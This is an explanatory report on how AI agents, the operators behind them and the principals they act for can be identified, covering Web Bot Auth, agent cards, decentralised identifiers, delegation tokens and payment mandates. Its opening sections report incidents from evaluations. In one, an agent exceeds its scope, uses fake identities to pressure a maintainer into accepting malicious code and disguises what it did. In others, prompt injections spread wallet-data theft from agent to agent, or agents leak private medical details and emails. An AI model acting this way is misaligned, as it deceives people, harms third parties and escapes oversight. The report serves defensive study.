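The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally became an unidentified controller. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge by agents built on seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

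In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempt.

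Banning one of the fake accounts would have hindered this agent very little, because it could open another. A traceable owner would have been more useful as someone to call than as someone to deter, since AISI never wanted the attack and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert from its own security monitoring. If the people the agent contacted had known whose it was, they could perhaps have got it stopped days earlier.

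The incident doesn't isolate the effect of an unknown operator either. The agent didn't declare who operated it in any run, and the maintainer rejected the code without knowing who the operator was. AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, and AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

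### Instructions that lose their origin

An agent may know which agent sent it a message without knowing who first issued the instructions in it. Microsoft Research tested this with a single message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to fetch the receiving agent's owner's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used over 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

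After the first step, every agent received the message from another victim, not the attacker. That may have made it look more trustworthy, but Microsoft Research reports no test in which the agents knew its origin. The message also requested wallet data quite openly, so an agent that never sends such data at another agent's request would have been safe without knowing anything about the sender. These agents were all on one company's platform, each tied to a human, so they faced much less opacity than agents on the open internet.

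Microsoft contrasts this result with its marketplace experiment, saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection there while even models like GPT-5 struggled in the network. This compares different models facing different attacks, so it doesn't show whether networks are more dangerous than markets.

Another network test is better evidence that origin matters. Alice told the agent Charlie that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's set-up and report back. Charlie wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding this message, asking what Bob's user hoped to do and whether there had been any problems. These questions didn't reveal Alice's involvement. Over five messages, Bob revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed these details to Alice.

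These questions would be harmless from a genuine helper. They were dangerous because of who would get the answers, which Bob couldn't learn by reading the questions more carefully. Bob needed to know who had set Charlie its task. Knowing who owned Charlie would not have helped much, because the owner was real, innocent and unaware of what the agent was doing. Microsoft Research notes that only someone who can trace messages across the network can see the pattern, and no single agent can do that. Reid and colleagues say more generally that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

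Instructions can also change after an agent has accepted them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways, including one on which it should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the text after each refusal, and eventually Ash complied in every case. It also removed people from the server because they were on a list of banned members that the researcher had planted.

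Ash shared the link with other agents without being asked. They received it as a recommendation from an agent they knew, but the researcher could rewrite the document at any time. This case shows how an outsider can keep control through a source that an agent has already approved. It is weaker evidence about the effects of not knowing the author, because Ash had written the constitution with the researcher, and whether Ash complied depended partly on the wording.

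AISI saw agents pass on instructions with no human attacker involved. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Those agents had the same goal as the first, so they might well have followed the advice even if they had known where it came from.

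Some agents refused to spread harmful instructions even though they could not verify the source. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who asked an agent to publish a fake system update on Moltbook. The update contained encoded text telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image and more than 14 variations of fake authority tags. The agent judged the requests by their content. This works well against openly harmful instructions, but it would not have protected Bob from a friendly questionnaire.

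Good habits can also spread among agents. On Microsoft's platform, the agents discussed the attacks, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research thinks the manifesto improved resistance, but did not compare these agents with a group that never saw it.

### Manipulation between known parties

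Identification would have done little to prevent some of the most effective manipulation in *Agents of Chaos*. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel and rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash eventually deleted researchers' names from its memory files, showed Alex a record of what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It also stopped answering uninvolved users.

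Ash knew who Alex was, and the complaint was partly justified. The pressure worked because Ash kept offering larger concessions to someone who said they were upset. The pressure ended when Ash's owner said Ash could stay on the server. Ash agreed at once, so its owner's identity was the one that mattered.

Other agents gave information to people who openly used their own names. A researcher called Aditya told Ash, an agent he did not own, that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email instead. More certainty about who was asking would not have prevented either error. The agents needed rules about what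 they could share with people other than their owners, and some way of enforcing those rules.

An agent may also fail to use readily available identity information. Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. An agent this hasty could pay a fraudulent seller before checking the seller's credentials. For such agents, the payment process would have to block payment until a check on the controller is complete.

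## Proving which operator sent a message

If a payment has to wait for a check on the other party, a program must be able to complete that check without human help. Programs can already check which internet domain a message came from, and the domain usually points to the agent's operator rather than its principal.

### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that bots and agents send to websites. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes its purpose as letting a site establish which service sent a request without taking the sender's word for it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which works as follows:

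1. The operator generates a private and a public key, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its domain.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software chooses which parts to sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs all of this with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the domain where the site can find the key file.
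4. The site fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, which also confirms the domain, and picks out the key that the request specifies.
5. The site checks that the signature fits and has not expired. It keeps a copy of the key file for later requests.

Suppose the sales-software company runs its agents from the domain sales.example, and one of them sends the laptop offer to the buyer's server at buyer.example. With invented values, the request would start roughly like this:

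| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /offers` | Deliver some content to the buyer's page for offers |
| `Host: buyer.example` | The site that should receive it |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="https://sales.example"` | The domain that publishes the key |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the receiving site's name and the line above |
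| `created=1790000000; expires=1790003600` | The signature is valid for one hour |
| `keyid="ba3e64"` | A fingerprint showing which key to use |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The protocol |
| `Signature: sig=:abc:` | The signature itself |

This signature does not cover the offer, which follows these lines, so someone could change the price or the bank account number and the signature would still pass. To protect the offer, the agent must compute a hash of the content (a short string that changes if the content does), put it in another line and sign that line too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch a page, and a compulsory hash would prevent agents from sending content as they produce it. A buyer that accepts payment details this way should insist on the hash.

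A valid signature shows that someone with a key from that domain signed the parts of the message it covers. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, so the buyer has to find out separately which company is behind sales.example. Meunier and Major also ask sites to distinguish an invalid signature from one they could not check, for example because the operator's server was down and the site could not download the key. Such a failure is not evidence against the sender.

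Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF, the internet standards body, set up a working group on 23 October 2025 and gave it until 30 April 2026 to finish an authentication specification, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). In late 2026, Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* still described the protocol as under development.

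Part of the delay may come from disagreement about its purpose. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several engineers asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss it, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Alissa Cooper suggested that a bot's identity is a poor proxy for its behaviour, and others worried that well-resourced companies would get preferential treatment. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. He has since co-written a rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which describes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. That might suit an overloaded site, but not a buyer who needs to know who is asking for $10,000.

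### Agent cards

A signed request shows where a message came from but not what the agent can do. In Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, an agent publishes this information in an *agent card*. The card gives the agent's name, the organisation that provides it, the address for messages, the login methods it accepts and a list of skills, such as "sells business laptops in bulk".

The protocol lets the provider sign the card but does not require it. The signer first puts the card into a standard form so that changes in spacing or entry order don't invalidate the signature.

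The signature doesn't prove that the card is accurate. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat such cards as self-declared descriptions and note that the protocol has no standard yet for an agent's own identity. A reader can test whether the address works, but the listed skills and the provider's name are only the agent's claims. A fraudster can write the wholesaler's name on a card and sign it with their own key.

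An agent can do damage by claiming false skills even if its identity is genuine. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent abuses its card to win most of the tasks on offer. The agent doesn't need to lie about who it is to carry out this attack.

Zou and colleagues propose that whoever supplies a skill or tool should sign the claim that an agent has it, and tie the claim to that agent's identifier so that others can't copy it. They have published only the design and left performance tests for later. Their method would help little with the laptops, since a toolmaker can confirm that an agent has ordering software but not that the wholesaler has any stock.

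### Decentralised identifiers

A *decentralised identifier*, or DID, is a string, such as "did:agent:1234", that its owner creates without applying to a central registry. Looking it up returns a document containing the owner's public keys. Some systems keep these documents on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across many computers.

In AgentDID, a system of this kind, the agent's creator generates two pairs of keys, one for changing the document and one only for signing the agent's everyday messages. An attacker who breaks into the agent and steals the everyday key therefore can't take over the identifier.

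The agent then asks an issuer for credentials. The issuer confirms who created the agent, tests some of its claims and signs the ones that pass.

When the agent later meets a buyer, the buyer's agent sends it a random number. The agent sends back a signed reply containing the number and its credentials. The buyer's agent looks up the agent's identifier to get the public key, then checks the signature and the number. It also checks that each credential comes from an issuer on its trusted list, describes this agent and has not expired. Xu and colleagues do not list a check for whether the issuer has withdrawn a credential before it expires.

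The researchers tested AgentDID on an Ethereum test network. Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices over the preceding year. They then ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once, and a full run took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Checking identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and most of the remaining time went on a small task to test whether the agent was working.

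Throughput rose from 0.07 completed runs per second with one pair to 3.25 with 50. The increase came mostly from running more pairs, because 50 pairs that each take 13.5 seconds and don't slow each other down would complete about 3.7 runs per second. Xu and colleagues wanted to manage the identities of millions of agents, and a test with 50 pairs is little evidence of whether their system can do that. A wait of several seconds is fine for a laptop order, but not for every page request to a website.

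### Whom the buyer has to trust

With Web Bot Auth, the buyer relies on domain registrars, certificate authorities and whoever runs the operator's web server. A mistake by any of them could let an attacker publish a key under the operator's name. With AgentDID, the buyer relies on the blockchain, the software that reads it and the issuers of the credentials.

The full title of the AgentDID paper calls the system "trustless", but this applies only to creating and looking up identifiers. A fraudster can register an identifier for less than a dollar, so a buyer learns almost nothing from one without credentials. Xu and colleagues assume that credential issuers do their job correctly, and agents still have no widely accepted issuer. They suggest that an issuer could, for example, confirm an agent's creator by finding the creator's identifier on a website with verified ownership, but the buyer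 would then be relying on domains again.

People already use domains, so the buyer may find the wholesaler's on an old invoice or in a trade directory, whereas a DID is a meaningless string until someone links it to a name. But a domain can change hands. If the wholesaler lets its registration lapse, the next owner can publish new keys there, and a site using Web Bot Auth would treat the new owner as the same sender. Taking over a DID would require the key that controls its document, but a wholesaler that loses that key has no registration company to ask for help.

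### IDs for single instances

Domain keys and agent cards usually identify a service, which may be holding thousands of conversations at once. The idea of identifying each conversation separately goes back at least to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which defines an *instance* as, roughly, one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

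Chan and colleagues compare their ID for AI instances to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID contains a unique identifier and attributes of the instance, such as its safety test results, earlier incidents, or the instances that created it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in another author's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Even without an attack, the reader still has to trust whoever wrote the ID. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and think services should stay open to instances without IDs.

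Companies have since built some of this. Web Bot Auth makes it harder to forge a domain's identity, but not an individual instance's. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has come closer with a preview of identities that distinguish agents running under the same account role. Biometric Update reports that these agents can use their identities with outside services and that AWS customers can trace actions to each agent. The preview works with only two AWS services, and it identifies a running program, which is not necessarily one user's session.

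Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), the protocol lets a business verify an agent and then open a session that only the holder of that agent's key can use. This makes it harder for one agent to use another agent's session.

Web Bot Auth is further from providing an incident history. Its working group's charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation to bots, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page. Meunier and Major also leave chains of delegation to a separate specification, so Web Bot Auth has no standard way to show which instance created another.

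### Stolen keys and replayed messages

Someone who steals the sales company's private key can sign as sales.example, and sites cannot distinguish those signatures from the company's own. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the company can only remove it from the key file and wait for sites to fetch the new version. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may keep a copy of the file for a day. If the company removes the key at noon, a site that saved the file at 11:59 could accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day.

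Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes seem to help mainly when the thief has copied only a signature, because a thief with the key can make new signatures. AgentDID lets the owner replace a stolen everyday key by changing the document on the blockchain. But Xu and colleagues' software also saves earlier look-ups to avoid waiting for the blockchain, so it may have a similar delay.

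An attacker can also misuse a signature without having the key. If a signature covers only the receiving site's name, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to that site until it expires. Encryption hides requests in transit, but a leaked server log or a dishonest intermediary could still expose one. The attacker could take the signature from a harmless message about delivery times and attach it to a message giving the buyer new bank details. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is long enough for this fraud. Signing a hash of the content prevents the attacker from changing the bank details. Stopping an exact copy requires a random number that the site accepts only once, so the site has to record the numbers it has seen.

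AgentDID's random number prevents a fraudster from reusing an old reply, but may not prevent them from forwarding a new one. Suppose a fraudster is posing as the wholesaler and the buyer sends a random number. The fraudster could send that number to the real wholesaler's agent as their own challenge, then forward the signed reply to the buyer. Including the buyer's identifier in the signed reply would expose this, but Xu and colleagues don't mention doing so. A Web Bot Auth signature has to name the receiving site, so forwarding it to another site fails.

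A careless site can let a fraudster impersonate another company without stealing its key. The fraudster publishes a key on their own domain and sends the site an ordinary request, so that the site saves the key. The fraudster's next request names sales.example but carries the fraudster's signature. If the site searches its saved keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the fraudster's key and attributes the request to sales.example. The impersonated company can't detect this, because the site never fetches the company's key file. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the domain and the key together.

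### Look-alike domains and dishonest customers

A fraudster can also register a domain such as sa1es.example, which replaces the letter l in sales.example with the digit 1, and publish a key there. Every signature made with that key will be valid. A program can spot the difference between the two domains, but only if it already has the correct one. The buyer could take the correct domain from an earlier invoice, but not from the offer itself. If the buyer has never heard of the company, it may have nothing to compare.

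Shared websites create a similar problem. Web Bot Auth lets an agent keep its key file at an address other than the fixed location, so a customer who can upload files to a hosting company's site could put a key at an address that begins with the company's domain. Meunier and Major point out that the encrypted connection confirms the domain but not who controls a particular page on it. Only a key at the fixed location can be attributed to the domain owner.

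The domain may also be genuine while the operator's customer is a thief. This matters more as operators sign requests for large numbers of users. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a "signed agents" category for its customers' security settings. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that end users generally direct these agents, while the platform that runs the agent or its browser signs the requests.

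An agent and the remote browser it works through can each sign the same request. In Meunier and Major's example, the browser company's signature shows that the company forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent, but not that the agent authorised the company to act for it.

An operator could help by separating its customers. Meunier and Major advise using different keys and key files for agents that others need to tell apart, so the sales company could give each merchant its own subdomain. The buyer could then block one dishonest merchant and keep dealing with the rest, but would still depend on the sales company to say who each merchant is. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which Rijo describes, serves the same purpose for blocking single accounts.

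### How many agents sign

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index signed its requests. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents had four members: ChatGPT Agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's directory also includes ordinary crawlers, for which it accepts other forms of proof, so the directory's size isn't a count of the agents that sign.

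The large consumer agents have been slow to start signing their requests. Help Net Security reports that Meta's Muse passed 5 million downloads by the end of September 2026. DataDome, a bot-detection company, found that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, and that few carried a signature by the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

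In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post for the security company Akamai, Maynard still counts Muse among the agents that give no verifiable identity. He adds that OpenAI's dots sign their requests when they run in the cloud but not when they use the customer's own computer. OpenAI tells customers to switch to their own computer if a site blocks the cloud browser, so a site that blocks signed requests may receive unsigned ones instead.

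For now, recipients can infer little from a missing signature. Meunier and Major say it doesn't even show whether the sender is a person or a program. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) nevertheless advises services to refuse unsigned consequential requests from agents. He acknowledges that this rule would miss agents that work in the customer's own browser.

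### The signature on the laptop offer

Suppose the laptop offer arrives with a valid signature from sales.example that covers its content. The signature shows that someone with that domain's key signed this price and bank account number, for this buyer, within the past hour. This rules out a fraudster who only copied the sending agent's name, and an intermediary who changed the account number. The buyer still doesn't know who runs sales.example, whether the wholesaler is one of its customers, or whether the wholesaler approved the offer. The signature would also be valid if an attacker had hijacked the sending agent.

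A signature is also weak evidence that a stranger is honest, since fraudsters can sign too. Suppose 5% of such offers are fraudulent, and that 20% of honest sellers sign but only 10% of fraudsters do. Then the fraud rate among signed offers is 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 2.6%. The order saves $200 and risks $10,000, so it breaks even at a fraud rate of about 2%. At 2.6%, the buyer would lose money on average even when the offer is signed.

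The signature becomes more useful on later orders. One of Meunier and Major's two aims is to let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before. A buyer that has received ten deliveries through sales.example has some reason to trust an eleventh offer from that domain. But if the sales company serves several hundred merchants from one domain, those ten deliveries may have come from a different merchant than the one making the eleventh offer.

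## Proving whom an agent acts for

The sales company could tell the buyer which merchant each offer comes from, but the buyer would have to trust the company. The wholesaler can provide better evidence by signing a statement that names its agent and limits what the agent may do. Most proposals for such statements adapt systems that people already use to log in to websites or pay by card.

### Three tokens

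Many websites let people log in with an account from another company, such as Google. That company, the *identity provider*, gives the website an ID token, which is a short signed statement about the user. The protocol for this, OpenID Connect, extends the older OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give one service limited access to another. For example, a user can let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline.

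The proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* extends both protocols to agents, with three tokens:

- The *user's ID token* contains information about the person. It is the same token that websites use for an ordinary login.
- The *agent-ID token* contains a unique identifier for the agent. It may also describe the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems.
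- The *delegation token* authorises the agent to act for the user, who signs it. It contains a reference to each of the other tokens (such as a hash), the limits on the agent's authority, and an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

The user logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs the delegation token. The hashes stop a thief from attaching one user's delegation to a different agent, because the agent-ID token would no longer match its hash.

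For the laptop offer, the user is whoever set up the agent at the wholesaler. Because the delegation token refers to the other two, it makes sense for the buyer's agent to check those first:

1. Confirm that an identity provider the buyer trusts issued the user's ID token.
2. Check the agent-ID token, and ask the sales agent to sign a fresh random number with its own key. Otherwise anyone who had copied the tokens could present them.
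3. Check the user's signature on the delegation token, and compare its references with the first two tokens.
4. Check that the delegation hasn't expired and that the user hasn't withdrawn it.
5. Compare the offer with the limits in the delegation.

If step 3 fails, nothing connects this user with this agent, and the buyer should stop. A failure at step 5 is less alarming because the agent still acts for the user. It is exceeding its authority, so the buyer could ask the user to approve the offer directly.

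Ordinary ID tokens don't quite fit this purpose. Each one names the website that requested the login, and login software rejects a token meant for a different website. The buyer's agent therefore has to ask the identity provider about the token instead of treating it as a login. The agent also needs the user's public key to check the delegation, and an ordinary ID token usually doesn't contain that key.

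The user's signature is not proof of the user's approval if the agent can produce it alone. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* notes that an agent may be able to click an approval button itself, and recommends that risky requests require a confirmation the agent cannot supply, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check. This precaution is especially important when the agent works inside its owner's browser.

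Relying on one identity provider is also a privacy risk, because the provider may be able to log every service that asks about a user. The paper that proposes the three tokens suggests *verifiable credentials* as an alternative or addition. The holder can present these directly, sometimes revealing only part of their content. The wholesaler could prove that it is a registered company without revealing which employee set up the agent. The drawback is that credential systems would need to reproduce the well-tested methods that login systems already have for renewing and withdrawing tokens.

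### Limits that a program can check

A wholesaler might tell its agent to sell surplus stock at a good price and keep sensitive customer data private. A person would roughly understand this, but two language models could interpret "sensitive" differently, and an attacker could try to manipulate either interpretation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* therefore recommends precise rules about resources, such as files, accounts and websites, as the foundation. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if someone has tricked the agent.

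The user does not have to write the rules by hand. In one example, a user asks to give an agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones. A language model translates the request into formal permissions, which the user corrects if necessary and approves. This method still depends on the user reading the permissions carefully. If the system asks for approval too often, people start granting it without looking, so the researchers propose saving these requests for unusual or sensitive actions.

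Rules about which resources an agent can access don't capture everything its principal cares about. A principal can easily bar an agent from the accounts folder, but a rule against making a bad deal is much harder to write. A wholesaler can approximate such a rule with limits on price, quantity and payment terms.

Telling the counterparty about an agent's limits can also prevent honest mistakes. The researchers imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's full access. The agent bases a diagnosis on the written records and ignores a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the delegation had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

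### A chain of two grants

An agent that passes work to another agent has to pass on some authority too. The basic rule is that it cannot pass on more authority than it has.

Suppose the wholesaler signs a grant that lets its sales agent sell goods and pass on part of this authority. The sales agent then signs a second grant to a negotiating agent that another company runs. The table shows one version of the second grant that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

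| Limit | Wholesaler to sales agent | Sales agent to negotiating agent, valid | Sales agent to negotiating agent, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Laptops and monitors | Laptops | Laptops |
| Largest order | $15,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Last day | 30 November | 15 November | 15 November |

The buyer's agent uses the wholesaler's public key to check the first grant, which contains the sales agent's public key. It uses that key to check the second grant, which contains the negotiating agent's public key, and then uses the negotiating agent's key to check the offer. It also compares the limits at each step.

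With the valid grant, a $10,000 laptop offer passes. With the invalid one, the check fails at the second grant because its $20,000 limit exceeds the $15,000 allowed, even though the offer is below both limits. A lenient program could apply the lower limit and continue. Rejecting the chain seems safer, because an agent that hands out authority it never had is faulty, hijacked or dishonest. Checking only the last grant would be worst, because the program would accept an $18,000 order that the wholesaler never allowed.

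This method works for a limit on each order but not on total spending. If a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, and that agent authorizes two helpers to spend $15,000 each, both chains pass the check even though the helpers can spend $30,000 together. A seller who deals with only one helper can't detect the problem.

One solution is to hold the money in an account that agents cannot overspend. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* describes a plan in which a human's account holds the funds and agents spend from it through smaller, capped wallets. If the account contains $20,000, the agents cannot spend more than that in total. As of August 2026, Cloudflare had announced this system but not launched its payment features.

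Keeping the full record of a long chain on one platform would make actions easier to trace, but it would also give one company a record of everyone's dealings. SpruceID, a digital identity vendor, considers this a bad solution. It wants counterparties to be able to confirm an agent's authority without every supplier in the chain having to identify and track the principal.

### Payment mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent wants to know whether the customer approved it, because the customer may later dispute the charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, addresses this with *mandates*, which are signed records of what the customer authorised. The original design has three:

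- A *cart mandate* covers a purchase that the customer approves in person. It lists the exact items and price, and both the shop and the customer sign it.
- An *intent mandate* covers a purchase that the agent will make while the customer is away. It sets conditions such as the kind of product, a maximum price and a deadline.
- A *payment mandate* goes to the card network and the customer's bank. It shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

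A cart mandate is strong evidence that the customer wanted this purchase. An intent mandate is weaker evidence, because the agent still chooses the product and often the seller. If a customer authorises "a laptop for under $600" and the agent buys one with a broken screen, the mandate is valid even though the customer didn't want that laptop.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay mainly help shops recognise legitimate agents. Visa's Jack Forestell said in a Cloudflare press release (2025) that merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers. Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). In Visa's scheme, the agent signs its request to the shop and can include details that help the shop recognise an existing customer.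 Mastercard registers agents and gives them a substitute for the customer's card number, so they never need the real one.

The details vary between schemes, but the information divides roughly like this:

| Party | About the customer | About the order | About the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Name and delivery address, if the order needs them | Items and price | Which recognised agent sent the order |
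| Card network | The card or its substitute number, and the bank behind it | Merchant and amount | That an agent took part |
| Customer's bank | The account holder's identity | Merchant and amount | That an agent took part |

The bank knows the most about the customer's identity but usually doesn't see what was in the basket, while the merchant sees the basket but may know little about the customer. In a dispute, they need to combine their records, and a signed mandate gives them a common text to compare.

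Some payment systems make the customer's identity less important, because a site that has already received a few cents for a request has little reason to ask who sent them. Fortune describes x402, an open protocol developed by a consortium including Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe. A website can use it to demand payment before delivering a page or data. Search Engine Journal explains that in Cloudflare's version, the payment clears before the request reaches the site's own server.

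All these schemes mainly protect the seller. The laptop buyer faces the opposite risk, that the seller will take $10,000 and deliver nothing, and a mandate from the buyer doesn't prevent that. Paying by card would help indirectly, because a payment company has to check who a merchant is before letting it accept cards, and the buyer could dispute the charge. The wholesaler's request for a bank transfer instead is a mild warning sign, though a 2% card fee would cost an honest seller $200, the same amount the buyer hopes to save.

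### Four tiers of user identification

Most website visits involve no payment, and many sites don't need a signed grant for every request. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed *Trusted Agent Delegation*, a framework in which a site chooses how much it needs to know about an agent's user. Rijo quotes its principle that the relationship between users and sites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation", meaning that a site should be able to recognise customers and hold them responsible whether they visit themselves or send an agent.

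Biometric Update describes the proposal's four tiers as follows. The last column applies them to Ezra's client who guesses passwords at a bank.

| Tier | What the site can recognise | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Ban Ezra and all her clients |
| Session | Requests from one agent instance in one session | End that session, though the client can start another |
| Account | The same user across sessions, through an identifier from the operator or a third party | Ban that client's account |
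| Unique | The same user everywhere, through a government ID or a credential such as World ID | Refuse that client even if they return with a new account or agent |

A news site might ask for nothing, while a bank might require the unique tier before it opens an account. The higher tiers make bans harder to escape but also make it easier for companies to link a person's activities across services. Users may also resist them. In a survey by Signicat, which sells identity checks, only 15% of 4,050 European consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity.

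The tiers identify the user but don't show what the user authorised. At the unique tier, a shop could know which person is behind an agent without knowing whether that person approved a $10,000 order. Site operators who want proof of approval would also need a delegation token or mandate.

The proposal also requires operators to act against a user when a site reports that the user is misusing an agent, so that the site doesn't have to block everyone else. Biometric Update compares this to email providers acting on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it grants an agent or operator verified status, so an operator that ignored reports would risk losing access to some sites.

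It isn't clear how well this would work. The operator would have to judge complaints against its own paying customers, and a shop might report a customer who had merely won a refund. An outside body could review disputed cases, but somebody would have to pay for it.

The framework is still a proposal, which Cloudflare presents as the start of a collaborative effort. So far, no operator is required to follow it. Tools for Humanity plans to update its delegation software to support the framework in the coming weeks and months.

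### Know-your-agent checks and company names

Some companies now sell "know your agent" services, modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. Such a service can check who registered an agent, which key the agent uses and what authority its principal has given it. It then issues a credential or answers questions from counterparties. The result is only as reliable as the check on the person or company that registered the agent, and vendors differ in how thorough that check is.

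Cloudflare's optional names for agents label an account without verifying its owner. Search Engine Journal quotes Cloudflare as saying it is "not trying to define a particular schema or other verification system". A merchant that wants to know how carefully someone checked the organisation behind a name needs another source.

A credential can name a company instead of a person. The vLEI, for example, is a signed digital version of the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. Bu lists it as one possible way to show which organisation authorised a task.

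A credential that names the company is more useful to the laptop buyer than one that names an employee, because the company owns the stock and has to deliver it. If the credential named "J. Smith", the buyer would have to find out whether Smith works for the company and is authorized to sell laptops. Naming the company also avoids sending Smith's details to every customer.

Several groups want to standardise these links. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, is developing the Open Delegation & Identity Standard, which is meant to connect the principal, the authority it has delegated and the agent instance taking the action (CoSAI, 2026).

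### Valid credentials that mislead

A person can lend or sell a verified account. The identity provider will still issue valid tokens, and the account holder can pass any extra login check on the borrower's behalf. A fraudster who expects to make $10,000 can afford to pay an account holder several hundred dollars. Investigators who trace the credential will then find a real person who may know very little about the fraud. Checking a face or fingerprint at the moment of approval makes it harder to use a stolen account, but does not stop an account holder who is willing to help.

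Shell companies cause a similar problem. A business register can truthfully confirm that a company exists even if the company has no staff or stock and its real owner is hidden. The buyer could win a lawsuit over the missing laptops and still recover nothing, because the company has no assets. The registration date, filed accounts and owners' names give better clues. A know-your-agent service might collect all of these, but a buyer should check which ones it examined.

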